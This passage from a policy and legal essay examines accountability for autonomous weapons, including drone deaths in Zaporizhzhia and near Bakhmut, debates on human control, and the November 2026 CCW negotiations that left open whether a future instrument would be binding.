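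The report is less consistent about human decisions. One of its three guiding principles is that engineers must build AI systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Elsewhere the commissioners warn against leaving risks to end users, who may have little power to correct flaws in the system. If "operators" means the people at the launcher, the principle puts the heaviest responsibility on people who did not build, test or authorise the weapon. This would probably be a mistake on Bhuta's account, in which responsibility is spread across many people.

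Keeping a person in the decision may also achieve little if that person only approves what the machine proposes. GC REAIM discuss this mostly for software that advises commanders. Besides automation bias, they describe anchoring, in which a machine's first estimate of casualties skews later human judgement even after new data contradict it. They also worry that commanders who rely on such software will lose the ability to assess proportionality without it. They recommend training, and design features that help operators question an output. Another technique would have the system flag morally hard choices and pass them to a person, but Lieblich's objection about hard cases applies here, and the system would need a working link to that person.

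The report's evidence is uneven. The commissioners acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. But they also write that research has "established" a "war bias" in autonomous weapons, citing a study of language models making military and diplomatic decisions. That study is a reason to worry about using chatbots as advisers in a crisis, but it provides very little evidence about software that recognises targets such as trucks.

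The report closely matches Bhuta's position on testing, authorisation and duties before use, but it covers far more than weapons and relies mostly on national policy. Of its five core recommendations, only the one on keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control calls for a legally binding commitment, though the commissioners would also accept national policy declarations as a route.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

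Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that proposals of this general kind will not close the gap. He was writing about a text by government experts at the CCW, but his argument matters just as much for Bhuta and the commission. Once jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, he says, only what people did before launch can count towards liability. The operators chose a category of target and never saw the particular thing the drone attacked. If the drone then kills someone in a way the commander could not have foreseen, the commander is unlikely to face prosecution. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a binding treaty with enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

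His main example is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays an investigation by the *New York Times*, gives the fullest account. Operators had directed the drone to the station, and its AI chose the target on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching them.

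Much of this account comes from one side in the war, through Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, but there is also physical evidence. Investigators had found small Nvidia computers and no remote-control antennas in the wreckage of other Russian drones, and they read unencrypted data listing the kinds of object the software was meant to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

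Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks "Who intended those deaths?" and answers that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But they also selected a petrol station in a city. Petrol stations are normally civilian property, and deliberately attacking one is a war crime unless it has become a military target, for instance by fuelling army vehicles. Although the drone was autonomous, someone chose this station, and a prosecutor could start by asking what whoever chose it knew about the station and the people likely to be there.

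The gap would be much harder to close if the station had been a lawful target and the operators had reasonably expected a clean hit. Three people would then have died because the software could not steer round a building, probably without anyone intending it. But testing can find this kind of failure. The drone was reportedly experimental, and under the rules that Bhuta and the commission favour, nobody should have authorised its use over a city until it could reliably avoid buildings.

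The other incident is less certain. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, but this relies on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones. He told *New Scientist* about it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The drones sent back no video, as AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports, and his company has not repeated the trial. The deaths are inferred from later flights, in which human pilots sent drones to the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, as InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) explains.

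After the story came out, Small Wars Journal (2026) asked whether the programmer, the commander or the government would be responsible for such killings. The question is easier to answer in this case because Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Anyone who launches a weapon with that expectation, knowing that civilians are in the area, has the knowledge that a war crime requires. The soldiers near Bakhmut were lawful targets unless they were wounded and out of the fight or trying to surrender, but drones set to attack everything they found would not have made those exceptions. The accountability gap is widest when users sincerely expect a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians and it fails to do so.

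Castellanos-Jankiewicz overstates the law when he writes that people must be able to predict and explain a weapon's choices fully in advance. The rule he cites requires only feasible precautions. He is right that once a drone is out of contact, everything depends on what people did before launch, and this is a good argument for Bhuta's approach, which places the main duties at that stage. But it also exposes a weakness in the approach, because a failure to test is normally a breach by the state and not a crime by the tester, and international law puts no direct liability on the company. GC REAIM acknowledges that companies have no direct liability and responds with recommendations to industry.

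Company liability would have limits too. The computer that investigators found is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot track every unit that resellers pass on. GC REAIM wants industry to create ways to track when others put AI systems to military use, which would be difficult for a part this cheap and common. Holding whoever wrote the targeting software liable would make more sense, but in this case they are presumably in Russia.

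Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it already had a duty to review the drone before using it. If it did, the test results and the name of the official who approved the weapon are in Russian files, and no foreign investigator can make Russia hand them over.

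## Human control, a ban and the UN negotiations

Bhuta told Fleming in October 2025 that a ban on autonomous weapons "might seem attractive" but would be ineffective. International law relies on the consent of states, so a treaty cannot bind states that refuse to join it, and some might refuse. Even if every state accepted a ban, the technology might change so fast that the ban soon stopped working. He wanted countries instead to converge on forms of regulation that they understood as effective ways of complying with international law.

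Bhuta was fairly optimistic that governments would recognise a common interest and that "an international framework can be agreed". The United States had once had a relatively cautious framework for autonomous weapons, he said, but the current administration rejected constraints it considered unnecessary. China, at least in its official statements, was urging a human-centred approach that took account of reliability and unnecessary risk. He saw the same approach in Britain, Australia and many western European states, including France and Germany. He feared that without such an international framework there would be an arms race, in which countries hurrying to keep up with each other would leave out the safeguards.

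The point about consent counts against any treaty, since states can refuse regulation as well as a ban. The 1997 landmine treaty suggests that a ban can do a lot of good without the great powers, but can lose members that feel threatened. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and armies used far fewer mines in the years that followed. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, moved to leave the treaty.

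### What human control would require

Much of the argument at the UN concerns what campaigners call meaningful human control, the requirement that people sufficiently understand and influence each use of force. This requirement could appear in either a ban or a set of regulations. Diplomats have preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but have argued over its meaning too, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

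The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey chaired, proposed three conditions for human control in 2014. A person must know the target area fully and be able to react to changes there. They must have enough time to think about the target, including whether the attack is necessary and proportionate. They must also be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Suppose the commander from the earlier example sends out a weapon to hunt for rocket trucks. If it may search only two fields near the front for forty minutes, the commander can find out roughly what is in them. Nobody can know that much about a whole town for a whole day. Much of human control therefore depends on limits on area and time, because they keep the weapon in surroundings that a person has considered. These limits also help with the recogniser's errors, since it made far more mistakes per correct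 hit in the town than near the front.

The ability to stop an attack is harder to preserve, because it depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A strict rule would exclude any weapon that keeps attacking after it loses contact, including the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. A looser rule might allow a weapon that a timer shuts down.

Bhuta has not endorsed any of these versions. In the interview he warned that "irresponsible approaches that do not ensure human judgement and lawfulness" could lead to escalation and unintended conflict. He also worried that operators might lack the training to know when to ignore a system's recommendation. But he did not say how much judgement the law should require, who should exercise it or when. The 2025 commission report has more on human responsibility, but he signed it with 17 others.

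Another international lawyer, Kevin Jon Heller, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the demand for human control rests on a flattering picture of human beings, who are imagined to see the battlefield accurately and reason calmly about it. He cites an experiment in which naval officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were during simulations. The officers ignored base rates (how common each kind of aircraft was) and the reliability of their information. They also remembered more of the evidence that fitted their conclusions. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

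Supervising a machine creates further problems. Automation bias affects both experts and novices, and warning them about it does not prevent it. People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from their own combat system that showed the aircraft was climbing. People are also bad at watching a screen for hours and then making a difficult decision in seconds. Heller expects these problems to get worse as weapons become faster and attack in swarms, and as they become more reliable, since operators check a reliable machine less.

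Heller's alternative is "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets, make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers, and then let it work. This is close to Bhuta's emphasis on testing and authorisation, but Heller is much more confident about the machines. He writes that it is "only a matter of time" before they comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do. In 2016, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos had warned lawyers against reasoning from machines that did not yet exist.

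Heller's evidence shows that a person with a stop button is a weak safeguard, but it is less convincing about the people who certify the weapon. They have more time than a naval officer with an aircraft approaching, but they can also neglect base rates, for example by approving the recogniser for use in the town because its error rate is only 2%.

### The experts' text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair kept revising a draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year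 later.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, commented on the draft before the final session. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also contained specific measures for human judgement and control. Its call for testing in realistic and variable conditions closely resembles Bhuta's own writing.

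The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Other supporters of a treaty were more positive. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made, but still considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

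The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained that a system still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of target and the system picks the objects within it. A drone set to look for rocket trucks would therefore qualify.

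In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari asks whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. The new wording might cover every part of such a network that is capable of contributing.

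This matters for Bhuta's approach because states have to know what to test. If a surveillance satellite can become part of an autonomous weapon, it may need a weapons review under Article 36, and Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended that. The governments had agreed on the wording but postponed the dispute over what it covered. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos had described similar tactics over definitions ten years earlier.

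### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, where they had to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a large majority of the 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

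Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Løvold describes how the majority gave way during the last night, when its proposal for a binding "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

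The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing".

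Bhuta had judged several of these governments well. The United States resisted constraints, as he would have expected. France and Germany were among 50 states that called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites a Guardian report. Britain, which he had put in the same group, did not back that call. Russia, whose position he did not discuss in the interview, did the most to decide the outcome.

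Bhuta may still be right that states can agree on a framework, because he gave no date and did not say it had to be a treaty. But the outcome in November weakened his argument that a ban would fail for lack of consent, because the governments most likely to refuse a ban also refused to negotiate binding regulation. Both "prohibitions" and "restrictions" disappeared from the text.

Bhuta could reply that regulation, unlike a ban, can spread without a treaty. Armies might adopt similar standards for testing and authorisation because they don't want weapons that hit their own troops, and allies might insist on these standards before fighting together. This is plausible for some kinds of error, but an army has less reason of its own to worry that its weapons might hit a bread van in a foreign town. The arms race that Bhuta fears would also give it a reason to skip the tests.

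Some campaigners now want to move the negotiations out of the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for this, and Løvold agrees. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty outside the CCW. Russia could not veto a treaty made this way, but it would not have to sign it.

### Weapons that target people

Bhuta expects new technology to outpace a ban, but Human Rights Watch, where he once worked, sees the speed of technical change as a reason for a treaty. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the conference, it warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". Campaigners argue that if governments wait, the weapons will be too common to control.

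Their proposal also covers fewer weapons than the word "ban" suggests. Human Rights Watch supports the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control. The ICRC would also prohibit any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence or that uses a target profile representing people. It regretted that the experts' draft had no such rule. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, after the conference, called on states to revisit a specific ban on these anti-personnel weapons.

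The ICRC's practical argument is that a person's legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat without a risk that an autonomous weapon would unlawfully attack such people. It also warns that police forces might use the weapons if armies developed them, and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

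The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons that attack objects to target only those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. The rule would probably also protect an ordinary truck carrying rockets, so a commander who wanted to destroy it would have to use a weapon aimed by a person. That is a real military disadvantage, and it may help explain why this limit, which was in earlier drafts, was missing from the draft that went to the experts' final session.

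Better testing might resolve some of these worries, but not the moral objection. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Christof Heyns had argued similarly in the opening chapter of Bhuta's book that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use force. Heller replies that the machine does not decide anything, because the people who chose its targets have already decided to kill, as they do when they fire a missile at a distant building. His reply is convincing when they chose a particular building, but weaker when they chose a category of target and the weapon then found someone they had never heard of.

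### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Valentin Jeutner, a lawyer at the universities of Lund and Oxford, argues that autonomous weapons are "already subject to comprehensive regulation" under both the law on when states may use force and the law on how they fight. Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) carries the abstract of his chapter. If he is right, NPR was wrong to conclude that the Geneva compromise leaves the weapons "unregulated" for two years. He also doubts that death by an autonomous weapon is necessarily more undignified than death by a weapon that a person operates.

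Bhuta likewise said in the interview that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, but that no specific framework covers autonomy or AI. The two views are compatible because the law can cover every attack without setting a standard for how many vehicles the recogniser must be tested on. Jeutner himself leaves open whether stricter rules are needed because of how these weapons change human decisions.

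A treaty could prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which is what the ICRC wants. Much of Bhuta's objection would not apply to such a treaty, because he was asked about banning autonomous weapons as such, and nothing he said in the interview excludes prohibiting some of them. A ban on weapons with effects that users cannot foresee and limit would mostly restate the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons, so states that refused it would have trouble explaining how they meant to obey existing law. New technology would not easily make the ban obsolete either, since it depends on what users can foresee and not on how the weapon works. Determining whether a weapon falls under the ban would require testing it, so the ban would need the kind of regulation that Bhuta recommends.

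His objection is stronger against a ban on weapons that target people. Armies facing large numbers of infantry would be reluctant to accept such a ban. The same drone may also be able to target tanks or soldiers depending on its software, which an army could change overnight, so a ban on particular machines would fail for the reason Bhuta gave. The ICRC tries to avoid this problem by prohibiting the target profile, whatever machine uses it. That rule would be hard to verify, because inspectors could hardly check every drone before launch. Investigators in Ukraine read the target lists in Russian wreckage, but a more careful army would encrypt them.
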